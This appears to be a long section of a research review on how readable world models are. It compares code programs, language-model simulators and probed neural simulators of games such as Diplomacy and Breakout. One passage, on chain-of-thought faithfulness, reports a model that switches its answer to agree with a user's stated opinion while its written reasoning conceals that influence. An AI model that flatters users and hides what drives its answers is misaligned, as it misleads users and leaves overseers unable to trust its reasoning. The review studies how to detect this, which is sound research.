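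The source code mattered much more in a simulated kitchen, where Codex had to work from a fixed set of recordings with few complete successes. The resulting programs finished all four chores in 92 percent of episodes with the source and 3 percent without it. The recorded rewards showed that a chore was done but not which one, and the source gave the coordinates and thresholds needed to tell. So an agent can extract rules from code and use them. But this code was the environments' own, written by people and correct by definition. An agent reading a learned world model would also have to notice when a rule was wrong.

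This success isn't evidence that people could read the same code. A coding agent can get through thousands of lines quickly, and in the tasks without fixed recordings Codex could also test its programs and revise them. The programs that Codex wrote show how far apart the two kinds of readability can be. One of them, for a StarCraft battle, chooses a target by the lowest value of this expression:

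```python
e[1][4]*.2 + e[1][5]*.1 + e[1][1]*2
```

A comment labels the three numbers as an enemy's health, shields and distance. Without it, a person would have to look up the game's observation format. Zhang and colleagues call such policies interpretable because people can inspect their rules, the same argument Tang and colleagues made for WorldCoder.

A program that is easy for people may not be easy for a language model. In *ScratchWorld*, Lin and Zhang (2026) asked seven leading models to predict what happens next in projects made with Scratch, a programming system for beginners. In the paper's example, a player moves a basket to catch apples. The basket is at position 208 and the right arrow adds 40, but the edge of the stage stops it at 240. There it catches an apple, and the score rises by 1. A model gets credit only for naming a value that changes and getting the new value right,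 because copying the old state would already match 98.8 percent of this example.

Showing the models the full program raised their scores by 22 to 52 points, but the best still reached only 55.4 percent. Lin and Zhang say a person can understand the rules of the basket game within a minute, but they didn't test this.

Rong and colleagues tested whether language models understand the same Java methods as people do. They report "partial alignment", with the better models reaching F1 scores of 72 or 73 percent. But a model that called every method understandable would score 72.6 percent, and on one of their measures five of the nine models did that. They also report that models agree most with professional developers, at 86.4 percent for those same five. Calling every method understandable would also produce this score, which is higher because the professionals understood more of the code.

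A better test is how often a model gives a higher score to a method that people understood than to one they didn't. This was close to 50 percent, or chance, for readers as a whole, but reached 74 percent for professionals with the best model and the most favourable threshold. The models tested were GPT-4o, two older GPT models and six small open ones. Today's leading models may do better, but for now a model's understanding can't stand in for a person's.

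### A test with all four forms

None of these studies shows people the same environment represented in all four ways, as a program, a causal graph, a language-model simulator and a neural network. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) has some tasks that would suit such a comparison. In them, people and language models choose the missing part of a picture from six options, notice when the rules change, or plan a route to a goal. But they learn each environment by interacting with it rather than by reading a model of it.

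The missing experiment could use an invented world. Suppose a robot with a four-level battery moves along four rooms, and a lamp, a door, a crate and a switch each have two states. That makes 4 × 4 × 2⁴ = 256 states and, with four actions, 1,024 transitions, too many for a participant to check one by one. The rules should be arbitrary, like the lava coffee, so that participants can't rely on common sense. The door might open only when the lamp is off.

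All four forms should make the same predictions, or the study couldn't separate the effect of readability from that of accuracy. The researchers can write the program first, then fit the graph's functions and train the network until both match the program on every transition. The language-model simulator gets the rules in its prompt. Its replies can vary, so the researchers should run it once on each transition, store the replies, and avoid questions where the stored reply differs from the other forms' predictions.

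No participant would see more than one form of the model, because the rules learned from one would carry over to the next. One group would read the code, a second the causal graph with a plot of each fitted function, a third the language model's prompt, and a fourth the neural network's weights with readings from probes. Everyone would also get the same 20 example transitions. A fifth group would get only those examples, as a baseline for measuring how much the others learned from reading the model.

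In the first part, participants predict the model's output on 16 new inputs without running it. As in *ScratchWorld*, they earn credit only for the variables that change. In half of the questions, the model should break a rule that participants have been told holds in the real world, so that anyone who answers from the rule instead of the model gets the question wrong. The researchers should also record time and confidence, because the Java readers were often confident but mistaken.

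In the second part, participants look for a planted error. They get a page with the correct rules and a new copy of the model, which may have a wrong rule, a missing rule or no fault. Some copies have no fault because otherwise a person who distrusts everything would do well. The same transitions must be wrong in every form of the model, so planting an error means editing a line of the program, changing an arrow and its function in the causal graph, rewording the language model's prompt, or retraining the neural network on the faulty answers.

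Participants should name a state and an action for which the model is wrong, and a computer can check the answer. Asking for the faulty line would be unfair to participants given the network, which has no lines of code. If the fault affects 16 of the 1,024 transitions, a random guess succeeds one time in 64. In this part, participants could run the model a few times, as an engineer would, with the same limit for everyone.

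Asking participants to say aloud what they think the rules are would help. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) did this with people playing ARC-AGI-3 games. It recorded 15 false conclusions about the rules in 144 attempts, and the players later corrected 11 of those conclusions. Language models reached 593 false conclusions in 119 successful attempts and corrected 451. The rates of correction are similar, but the totals are hard to compare because the models wrote down far more of their reasoning. Prompting every reader to state each rule would reduce that problem.

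The study would need more people than Madumal and colleagues had. Their confidence intervals imply that scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. A comparison of two groups would therefore need about 85 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1.2 points, which is half their main effect. All five groups together would need about 425 people, and correcting for several comparisons would raise that number.

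A second round should use a world whose program runs to several hundred lines. In the small world, people who read the program have an obvious advantage because they can trace every line in a minute or two. They may lose that advantage in a program with hundreds of interacting rules, where a graph could at least show them which parts to ignore.

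## Language models that predict a text world one step at a time

As the vacuum example showed, a person can read a language-model simulator's inputs and outputs but not the computation between them. But the inputs may include written rules, and the outputs may include the model's reasoning. Both seem to explain how the model makes its predictions.

Take a text game in which a cup stands in a sink and the player turns on the tap. In JSON, a common format for structured records, the step looks roughly like this:

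```
state    {"sink": {"isOn": false}, "cup": {"in": "sink", "contains": "nothing"}}
action   turn on sink
next     {"sink": {"isOn": true},  "cup": {"in": "sink", "contains": "water"}}
```

The action itself changes only the sink. The cup fills because of how this world works, so the language model has to predict a consequence that isn't stated in the action.

*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent that operates websites plans its actions. One language model proposes several actions (such as clicks), a second predicts how each would change the page, and a third scores the predictions against the goal. The agent takes the action with the highest score. If the agent looks several steps ahead, an early prediction error carries over into later predictions.

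The language model can write the whole next state or only the changes. In their survey, Li and colleagues recommend whole states for compact worlds and changes for web pages, which are long and mostly stay the same after a click. A person can check a list of changes faster, but has to know the previous state to notice a missing change.

### Early tests, with and without written rules

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, Reasoning via Planning, and tests it on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Software lists the legal moves, and the language model rates them and predicts what each would do to the blocks involved. The software then adds the new facts to the text description of the puzzle and deletes those that no longer hold. The system uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose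 which moves to explore. With Meta's LLaMA-33B, it solved 64 percent of puzzles that need two to six moves. The same model solved almost none when it had to write out a plan directly.

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction step on its own. Their benchmark, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, has 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday tasks and elementary science, and GPT-4 had to predict about 3,000 of them. Each prompt included the true current state, so mistakes couldn't build up from one step to the next. GPT-4 was tested with rules written by one of the games' authors, with rules written by a language model that had read the game's code, and with no rules.

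The table shows the percentage of correct predictions when GPT-4 wrote out the whole next state. The first three columns of figures cover only the steps in which something changes.

| Rules in the prompt | Whole step | Direct effect of the action | Further effects, such as the cup filling | Reward and end of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 70.8 | 24.4 | 61.5 |
| From a language model | 59.0 | 76.1 | 44.1 | 92.1 |
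| From a game author | 59.9 | 77.1 | 38.6 | 81.8 |

Rules greatly improved GPT-4's reward predictions, but even with rules written by an expert, it got four in ten whole steps wrong. It predicted most simple yes-or-no properties correctly. Its errors were concentrated in predictions that needed arithmetic or general knowledge, such as the temperature of bathwater or the focus of a camera.

Four of the researchers tried the task using the same expert rules, on the five games where GPT-4 did worst. They were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4 on the same transitions. The comparison is unfavorable to GPT-4, because the researchers chose transitions that it would get right about half the time. But it shows that the rules contained enough information for a person to work out most of the answers.

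It also limits how well these readers could have predicted GPT-4's output. Even if they had made only mistakes that GPT-4 also made, their answers would have matched its output on at most about 70 percent of the transitions. In a game about taking photographs, the people scored 83 percent and GPT-4 scored zero, so at most 17 percent could have matched. The simulator's predictions may therefore differ from what someone would expect after reading the rules.

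GPT-4 is now an old model, and overall scores on this benchmark can be misleading. Figures from Wu and colleagues imply that about 59 percent of the test transitions leave the state unchanged, so a program that copied its input would score about 59 percent overall. They trained a much smaller language model by rewarding correct predictions, and it scored 63.2 percent overall, close to GPT-4's 64.8 percent. When the state changed, however, the smaller model was right only 33.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for GPT-4 when GPT-4 listed only the changes.

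Newer models still have trouble applying written rules, as the *ScratchWorld* tests showed even with the complete program in the prompt.

### A rulebook that the agent writes for itself

The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) writes an English rulebook for the game it is playing. It uses Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, and starts with only a list of the available actions. After every five games, it reads the record of play and revises the rulebook, along with a playbook of strategic advice. During play, the language model reads the rulebook, predicts the result of each action in English, and picks the most promising action.

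One of its games is Minesweeper on a 5 × 5 grid with three hidden mines. The player has to reveal every safe square, and each revealed square shows how many of its neighbours contain mines. The rulebook printed in the paper explains the numbers correctly. But it also says that the player wins when the final board contains no mines and no unrevealed squares, which can't happen because the three mined squares have to stay unrevealed. A few lines later, it correctly says that the player wins by revealing all the safe squares.

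The paper also prints the agent's predictions for a nearly finished board. For the last safe square, the agent predicts a win with three mines still unrevealed. This prediction is correct but contradicts the first of the two winning conditions. The paper doesn't say whether the agent had this version of the rulebook at the time, so the example doesn't prove that the language model ignored a rule it had been given. Still, a reader of the rulebook couldn't have known which condition the language model would follow, or whether it would rely on what it had learned about Minesweeper in training. In a program with two conflicting conditions, a reader could trace which one took effect.

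The prediction also leaves out the number that the revealed square will show, which must be 2 because two of the square's neighbours are mines. The text doesn't specify the next state, even though it reads like a full account of what will happen.

Correct rules didn't guarantee good play either. Qwen3-4B won 26 percent of Minesweeper games when given the true rules, while the agent won 54 percent with rules it had written itself. The agent also had a playbook and weights trained on the results of its games, so the rulebook wasn't the only difference. In a transfer test, the agent trained on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. It then won 47 percent of Minesweeper games with no further change to its weights, although it kept updating its rulebook and playbook. Much of its skill at Minesweeper was therefore an ability, developed in another game, to learn and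 apply rules, and a person who read only the rulebook wouldn't see it.

The rulebook mattered, since a version of the agent without one hardly improved at Minesweeper. But it influences the predictions without determining them. Someone could delete the impossible winning condition in seconds, but would then have to test whether this changed any predictions, and whether it changed only the ones it should.

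### Three examples, or 40,000 games

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested seven language models on next-state prediction, with and without three examples in the prompt. On SciWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments, the examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 56.83 to 73.08 percent. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its accuracy fell from 58.80 to 56.65 percent, although the other six models improved.

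The paper presents the gains as evidence that language models already have a good deal of knowledge about how such worlds work. That is probably true, but a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real text exactly, so Claude may have learned the wording of SciWorld's messages from the examples as much as what happens in SciWorld.

Training worked much better than prompting. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, trained on 40,000 recorded attempts at SciWorld tasks, reached 98.60 percent. But the trained model was harder to inspect, because what it learned is stored in its weights. A person can read and edit rules or examples in a prompt, whereas correcting something the trained model has learned requires finding suitable recordings and training it again.

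The researchers then had agents carry out tasks inside the trained simulators and replayed the same actions in the real environments. In SciWorld, agents completed an average of 42 percent of tasks in the simulator, 41 percent on replay and 45 percent when they worked directly in the real environment. In WebShop, the averages were 22 percent in the simulator, 20 percent on replay and 30 percent in the real shop. Replays did worse than direct work in the real shop partly because the simulator had to generate its own search results. When the researchers started the simulator from real search results, GPT-4o's success rate on replay rose from 56 percent of its real-shop rate to nearly 100 percent.

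Even this imperfect simulator was useful for checking purchases, which can't be undone in WebShop. Before buying, the agent simulated the outcome and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61 to 65 percent with up to four checks, but only to 62 percent with up to 50.

### Plans that succeed only inside the language model

In SciWorld and WebShop, nothing happens unless the agent acts. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied worlds in which others act too. One was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. Once all the orders are known, the rules determine the next board. The language models received the board in a compact notation, where "F LON" means a fleet in London. The prompt contained neither the map nor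 the rules, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

Given every player's orders, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole next board correctly 40.5 percent of the time, less than the 51.1 percent for a simple program that assumes every order succeeds. Qwen3-8B reached 93.8 percent after training on 320,000 transitions. But a player planning a move doesn't know the other players' orders. Given only one player's orders, GPT-6-Sol was right 7.5 percent of the time and the trained Qwen3-8B 24.4 percent.

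To see how this affects plans, Ni and colleagues had DipNet, a program that imitates human players, command one country for ten rounds. DipNet played from 500 starting boards with each language model simulating the game. They then replayed its orders in the real rules engine, where the opponents responded to the true board. DipNet succeeded if its country ended with at least as many supply centres, the territories that players compete for, as it had at the start. When DipNet played in the engine from the beginning, it succeeded 65 percent of the time.

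| Language model | One player's orders: inside | One player's orders: replayed | All orders: inside | All orders: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 20,000 transitions | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 transitions | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |

When the language models had to imagine what the opponents would do, their predictions made plans look far better than they turned out to be, presumably because the imagined opponents resisted too little. Most of this overestimate disappeared when the models were given all the orders. GPT-6-Luna's 18.2 percent is low partly because it often produced invalid boards, which counted as failures.

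Ni and colleagues also tested a more realistic agent that looks at the true board each round before choosing its next orders. They used a trained language model to choose among several candidate sets of orders. When the model was given only the agent's own orders, more candidates increased the gain it predicted for its choice but not the real gain. The vacuum robot that kept sucking at a clean floor had the same problem.

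A person who knows Diplomacy can notice an impossible move in a predicted board. If the board is possible but wrong, though, they can't tell whether the language model guessed the opponents' orders badly or misapplied the rules. In a further test, the language models wrote down the opponents' orders before the board. GPT-6-Sol got 11.9 percent of the boards right, while the rules engine got 17.1 percent right from the same written orders. So in at least 5 percent of cases, GPT-6-Sol wrote orders that lead to the correct board and then wrote a different board, which means that even a statement written just before a prediction may not determine it.

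### Different answers to the same question

A language model may return different outputs for the same input, unlike a program without random numbers. Ni and colleagues found 17 groups of identical prompts among their Diplomacy tests. They had set the "temperature" to 0, which makes a language model choose the most probable continuation at every step. Even so, GPT-6-Sol predicted the same changes every time in only 3 of the 17 groups, and GPT-6-Luna in 2. This measure is strict, since one army in a different place counts as a difference. The trained Qwen models gave identical predictions in all 17 groups.

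Variation in a language model's replies to the same question limits simulatability. If the model predicts in six calls out of ten that a door opens and in the other four that it stays locked, a reader who always gives the more common answer will be right 60 percent of the time on average, which is the best any reader can do. A study that ignored this limit would count the simulator's inconsistency as reader error. Storing one reply for each question removes the problem, but readers are then predicting the stored replies, not what the language model would return if the planner called it again.

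Corrections also become harder to judge. If somebody edits a rule in the prompt and the prediction changes, the edit may not be the reason. Ni and colleagues changed one player's orders in ways that did not affect the true next board. Even with all the orders in the prompt, GPT-6-Sol predicted a different board in 83 percent of these cases, and the results from the repeated prompts suggest that variation between calls accounts for part of this. To find out what an edit did, one would have to run the old and new prompts several times each and compare the two sets of answers.

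Hao and colleagues used this variation to measure confidence. For mathematical word problems, their system asks the language model the same question several times and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If eight answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.8. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The Qwen models whose answers never varied still got more than a third of the boards wrong when they had every player's orders.

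### Testing whether the stated reasoning foretells the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to give readers the rule they are missing. A simulator might explain that the cup fills because it is under a running tap. But this reasoning may not be faithful to how the model made its prediction. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) offers some of the best recent evidence on faithfulness, although it used multiple-choice questions rather than world models.

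In one of their examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which their husband had said he was saving for the morning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answers yes. If the user adds, "I think the answer is no", it answers no. In its reasoning, the model describes the offence as minor and gives no indication that the user's opinion made a difference. A person who believed this reasoning would wrongly expect the same answer without the added sentence.

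The test works like this:

1. The language model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers change the question, for example by removing the user's opinion, and record the new answer.
3. A second language model acts as the reader. It sees the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the changed question.
4. The same reader tries again without seeing the reasoning. The difference between its two scores measures how much the reasoning helped.

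Before any special training, most of these influences did not show in the reasoning. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a planted hint that had changed the answer was detectable from the reasoning only 12 percent of the time. Hase and Potts then trained gpt-oss-120b on reasoning that let the reader predict correctly, including rewritten versions of reasoning that had failed to do so. Detection rose to 87 percent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 percent of the cases where the hint had made no difference. In the donut example, the reasoning now mentions adjusting the answer to match the user's opinion.

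The improvement didn't extend to every kind of change. Hints *against* an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, remained hard to detect in the reasoning of a different model, Qwen3-235B. More general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question, matter more for world models, but the reasoning helped the reader little with them. Training made the reasoning more informative on two sets of these questions, where its contribution to the reader's accuracy rose from 1.5 percentage points to 2.4 and 3. Hase and Potts deliberately made these cases difficult by selecting changes for which the two language models disagreed about the correct answer. People might read the reasoning differently from a language model.

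The method would be easy to apply to the vacuum world. Suppose the simulator's explanation is that sucking in cell 1 earns a reward because the cell is dirty. A reader would infer that there is no reward when the cell is clean. The researcher can test this by making the cell clean and querying the simulator again. The vacuum world has only 24 transitions, so the researcher could check how many of the other 23 answers a reader can correctly predict from each explanation. In a larger world, the researcher would have to sample the changes, and might miss the important ones for the same reason that random games missed the tie-break.

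### Keeping the state in records

Some systems divide the work between a language model and other software. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes a role-playing game that stores its whole world as JSON files, with records for towns, characters and the player. On each turn, a language model receives the relevant records and returns a description for the player and a list of proposed changes to the files. Software checks the changes and applies only the valid ones.

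When a player walks into a tavern, for example, the language model describes the smell of ale and proposes changing the player's position from the town square to the tavern. The software checks that the position has the right format, that the player is allowed to change it, and that the game's rules permit the move. It then updates the file and adds the change to a log.

The log is more useful than a chat transcript for the first of the four questions, because a person can read exactly which facts are true in the game and find the turn on which any of them changed. But the log doesn't show why the language model proposed a change, so it is not much help with the second question, predicting what the model will propose next. A reader can only rule out changes that the checks forbid.

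For the third question, finding a wrong or missing rule, the checks catch illegal changes but not every wrong one. If the language model moved the player to the docks by mistake, the change could pass all three checks as long as the player was free to walk there. If the model forgot a change, such as deducting the price of a drink from the player's money, the checks would have nothing to examine. A person could spot either error in the log. Details that the records leave out can also become inconsistent. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other.

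Someone can easily correct a fact by editing one record without changing the others, but correcting the language model's tendency to repeat the mistake is no easier than before, unless the mistake breaks a rule that someone can add to the checks. The log preserves every state, but repeating a run exactly would also require a recording of each reply from the language model, since new calls may produce different replies. Huang and colleagues had about five informal testers and have only planned a proper study of players, so they can't yet say whether people find such a world easier to understand.

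In a stricter division, code would make all the changes and the language model would only write the descriptions. In the vacuum world, the dozen-line program would compute the next state and the reward, and the language model would report that the robot has cleaned the floor. The answers to all four questions would then be the same as for a code world model. The description could still be wrong, for example by calling a floor clean when it is dirty in the record. This could mislead a person who read only the description, but it wouldn't affect a planner that works from the record.

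Code can't make every prediction when the world includes other people. In Diplomacy, a rules engine can compute the next board from a set of orders, but something still has to guess what the other six players will order. If a language model writes down those guesses and the engine computes the board, a reader who finds an error in the predicted board at least knows that it came from the guesses.

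## Two neural simulators of Atari games, examined with probes

A neural world model that learns a game from pixels and actions stores anything it learns about balls and walls in its weights. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, searched two such models, IRIS and DIAMOND, for representations of the objects that a player sees. The models had learned to simulate the Atari games Pong and Breakout. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball off it to knock out rows of bricks.

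### How the networks predict a frame

IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens. An image encoder lays a 4 × 4 grid over the 64 × 64 pixel frame and gives each region one of 512 learned codes. Each code takes 9 bits, so a frame takes 144 bits. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts the next frame's tokens from the tokens and actions so far. A decoder turns the tokens back into a picture.

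DIAMOND produces pixels directly, by diffusion. It starts with random noise and removes it over several passes, guided by recent frames and actions, to leave a picture. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RolloutFaith* that DIAMOND uses only the latest four frames as visual input and carries no other memory from one step to the next. If the ball is missing from all four, the model has no record of where it was.

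Dreamer is a family of models that do keep a memory. (Its third version, DreamerV3, supplied the pictures in Singh and colleagues' coffee-making study.) Its state has two parts:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t)$$

The network computes the memory *h* from the previous state and action without any randomness. The second part, *z*, is drawn at random and fills in what the memory leaves uncertain. During real play the network uses both *h* and the new image to choose *z*, but in a rollout it predicts *z* from *h* alone. A decoder can turn *h* and *z* into a picture, but the agent learns directly from *h* and *z* without needing it.

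Someone watching DIAMOND's rollout sees every frame the model will use for its next prediction. But Dreamer's memory can carry information that never appears in the picture, so finding it requires another tool.

### Reading a variable and then changing it

The usual tool is a probe. The researcher runs the network on thousands of frames, records the activations at one layer, and fits the probe to them. For Atari games, the probe has to predict positions, and the true values come from the console's memory. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network; Zhang's had two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 units.

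The usual score for a probe is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *y* is the true value, *ŷ* is the probe's prediction and *ȳ* is the average true value. Suppose that the ball is at 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four frames and the probe answers 12, 18, 33 and 37. The squared errors add up to 26 and the squared distances from the average to 500, so R² is 0.95. A probe that always answers with the average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

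Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023, made this method well known. They trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Nonlinear probes could still predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probes' output matched a different board, the network's predicted moves shifted towards those legal on that board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also work if they are trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white.

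Othello-GPT's input never shows the board, so the network must have computed the position from the moves. The result of the edit could also be checked against Othello's rules, which determine the legal moves on the altered board. Zhang's Atari study is weaker in both respects.

### Where is the ball?

Zhang fitted probes to 10,000 frames of each game. The table gives the R² for Breakout at the best layer.

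| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
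| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

An R² of 0.85 leaves a typical error of 39 percent of a standard deviation, or about 11 percent of the field's width if the ball is equally likely to be anywhere across it. For the vertical position, where R² is 0.58, the typical error is about 19 percent of the height. A person who relied on this probe would often expect the paddle to hit a ball that it was going to miss. In Pong, linear probes located the ball much better, with an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, perhaps because the picture has no bricks.

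The last three rows are controls, which show how well a probe would do if the trained model had contributed nothing. For the paddle, a linear probe on the raw pixels reaches 0.9989, so the 0.9994 from IRIS is almost no evidence of what IRIS has learned. The same is true for the game score.

The controls for the ball are less convincing than they look. The probe on raw pixels scored −1.31, which means that it overfitted, learning coincidences in its training frames that didn't hold in new ones. A probe that found nothing useful should score about 0, because it would do best by always predicting the average. If the raw-pixel probe used all three colour values of each pixel, it had 12,288 inputs and only 8,000 training frames. Even with shuffled labels, where there is nothing to learn, the probe scored −0.51. Zhang takes the raw-pixel score as a sign that the world models extract structure that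 the pixels don't readily give. A fairer control would limit the probe to the same number of inputs each time.

Overfitting may also explain a strange result within DIAMOND. At one of its later stages, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position while the nonlinear probe scored 0.91, so the information was present but the linear probe did not recover it. Zhang describes the representations as approximately linear, with gaps between the two kinds of probe of at most 0.06, but the paper's table shows a gap of 0.10 for DIAMOND, from 0.81 to 0.91. That difference roughly halves the unexplained variation, from 19 to 9 percent.

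Comparing IRIS's parts is more informative. A probe on the image encoder's output alone gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85. Almost everything the probe reads is therefore available before the transformer, the part that predicts the future, runs. Zhang suggests that the encoder locates objects and the transformer handles change over time. This is plausible, but Zhang acknowledges that probes on single frames can't fully test it.

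### Does the network use what the probe found?

A probe may pick up information that the network itself ignores. To check, Zhang shifted the activations in IRIS's fifth layer along the linear probe's direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

Here *ŵ* is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the shift. Zhang measured how much the predicted probabilities of the next tokens changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The correlation between α and the divergence was about 0.97 for both the ball's position and the paddle's. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations.

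The correlation can't support that conclusion, because almost any direction should produce it. The divergence is 0 when there is no shift and can never be negative, so for small shifts it grows roughly as the square of the shift:

$$D_{KL}(\alpha) \approx c\,\alpha^2$$

The direction affects the constant *c* but not the correlation. For evenly spaced shifts starting at 0, the correlation between α and α² is √(15/16), or about 0.97. A random direction should therefore also score about 0.97 if it affects the output at all. The divergences in the experiment were small (0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball at a shift of 40), so the approximation may well apply. Zhang doesn't report trying random directions.

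The paper also doesn't check where the ball went. If a shift should move the ball ten pixels to the right, the next frame should show it there, with the bricks and paddle unchanged. The divergence would be just as large if the ball had disappeared or the score had changed. Zhang infers from the paddle's larger effect that the model relies on it more, but a shift of 40 may correspond to a different number of pixels along each direction. The paper reports these interventions only for IRIS in Breakout, so we can't draw conclusions about DIAMOND from them.

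### Edits that have a right answer

Yao and colleagues ran a stricter test on DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and a third model, STORM, which combines random latent states like Dreamer's with a transformer. The three environments were a pole balanced on a cart, the survival game Crafter, and CoinRun, a game of running and jumping. The researchers let each model predict four frames, edited its activations once while it produced the next, and then let it run for eight more steps on its own. They compared every predicted frame with the real one and scored it from 0 to 100. They repeated the rollout without the edit and with a random edit of the same size.

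Two of the ten editing methods used probe directions. Over the eight later steps, these edits changed the average score by less than one point in 14 of 18 cases. The best result was for DIAMOND in CoinRun, where a probe-based edit raised the score by 2.25 points and a random edit raised it by 0.01. In Crafter, the same probe-based method lowered DIAMOND's score by 1.06 points. So editing along a probe's direction can raise the score more than a random edit does, but it isn't a dependable way to correct a prediction.

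Yao and colleagues got better corrections by replacing the activations with those the model computes from real observations. Later predictions then improved in all nine combinations of model and environment, by 0.9 to 10.8 points. This method requires already having the real observations, but it shows that the layer can hold a useful correction, which the probes mostly did not identify.

Corrections also fade. In one CoinRun example, an edit raised the accuracy of STORM's terrain prediction from 72 to 96 percent. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70 percent, compared with 61 percent for the rollout without an edit. To see what carried an effect forward, the researchers restored one part of the model's state at a time. In DIAMOND, restoring the newest frame removed most of the effect. In DreamerV3, the memory *h* carried the effect, although the edit was made to *z*.

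Even a lasting edit changes only one rollout. The weights stay the same, so the model will make the same mistake the next time the situation comes up. Deleting a line from a program, by contrast, changes every later prediction that would have used it.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, followed an edit through a small recurrent model of two colliding discs. The model's state has 192 numbers, and an earlier study had found that changes along just four directions could alter a disc's velocity. One step after such an edit, at most 14 percent of its effect (measured by squared length) still lay along those four directions. It hadn't scattered at random, though. For small changes, a matrix *J* describes how each number in the state affects every number one step later, and multiplying these matrices gives the effect after *k* steps:

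$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0$$

Carrying the original four directions forward in this way captured 87 to 97 percent of the effect at the first step and a similar share at the twelfth. The directions that matter therefore keep changing, in ways that depend on the situation, so a person who labels one direction "velocity" can't expect the label to hold for the rest of the rollout. Chen and Liu leave open whether the next values of some small set of variables could be computed from their current values alone, which a readable rule would require.

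A network can also spread one variable across many directions. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied large networks trained to fill in or predict missing parts of videos. They tried to change a ball's direction of motion, as read by their probes. The average error was more than 80 degrees when they edited along a single probe direction, close to the 90 degrees expected from random guessing, and less than half a degree when they edited along all the probe directions together. The probes needed about 40 to 50 separate features to capture the direction of motion, and these barely overlapped with the features that distinguish possible from impossible events. If the networks contained something like a physics engine, with one variable for direction that every calculation shared, the two sets of features should have overlapped more.

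Joseph and colleagues edited encoders, which represent a video, and did not test rollouts. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that probe directions can make an encoder's internal representation more or less physically plausible. Its edited states were not turned back into video either, so nobody could see whether a ball in the video moved differently.

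### A variable without its rule

To predict the next frame of Breakout, a model needs the ball's position and velocity, and it has to reverse that velocity when the ball hits a wall. Zhang's probes for Breakout covered the ball's position, the paddle and the score, but not velocity. Even a probe that found velocity wouldn't have shown how the model changes it at a wall. Similarly, in the vacuum world, a probe could read `clean1` perfectly from both the correct model and the faulty one, since both contain the variable and differ only in whether sucking at a clean floor earns a reward.

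Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this with the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They used the true simulator as the world model and added increasing amounts of noise to its transitions. Probes still read the state with an R² of 1, because the model still contained the same variables, but the planner earned less reward as the noise increased.

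Their test of the rule itself compares two routes to the same place. One starts from the encoded present and applies the learned transition. The other lets the real environment take the step and then encodes the result. If the model has the rule right, they agree:

$$\hat{f}(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$$

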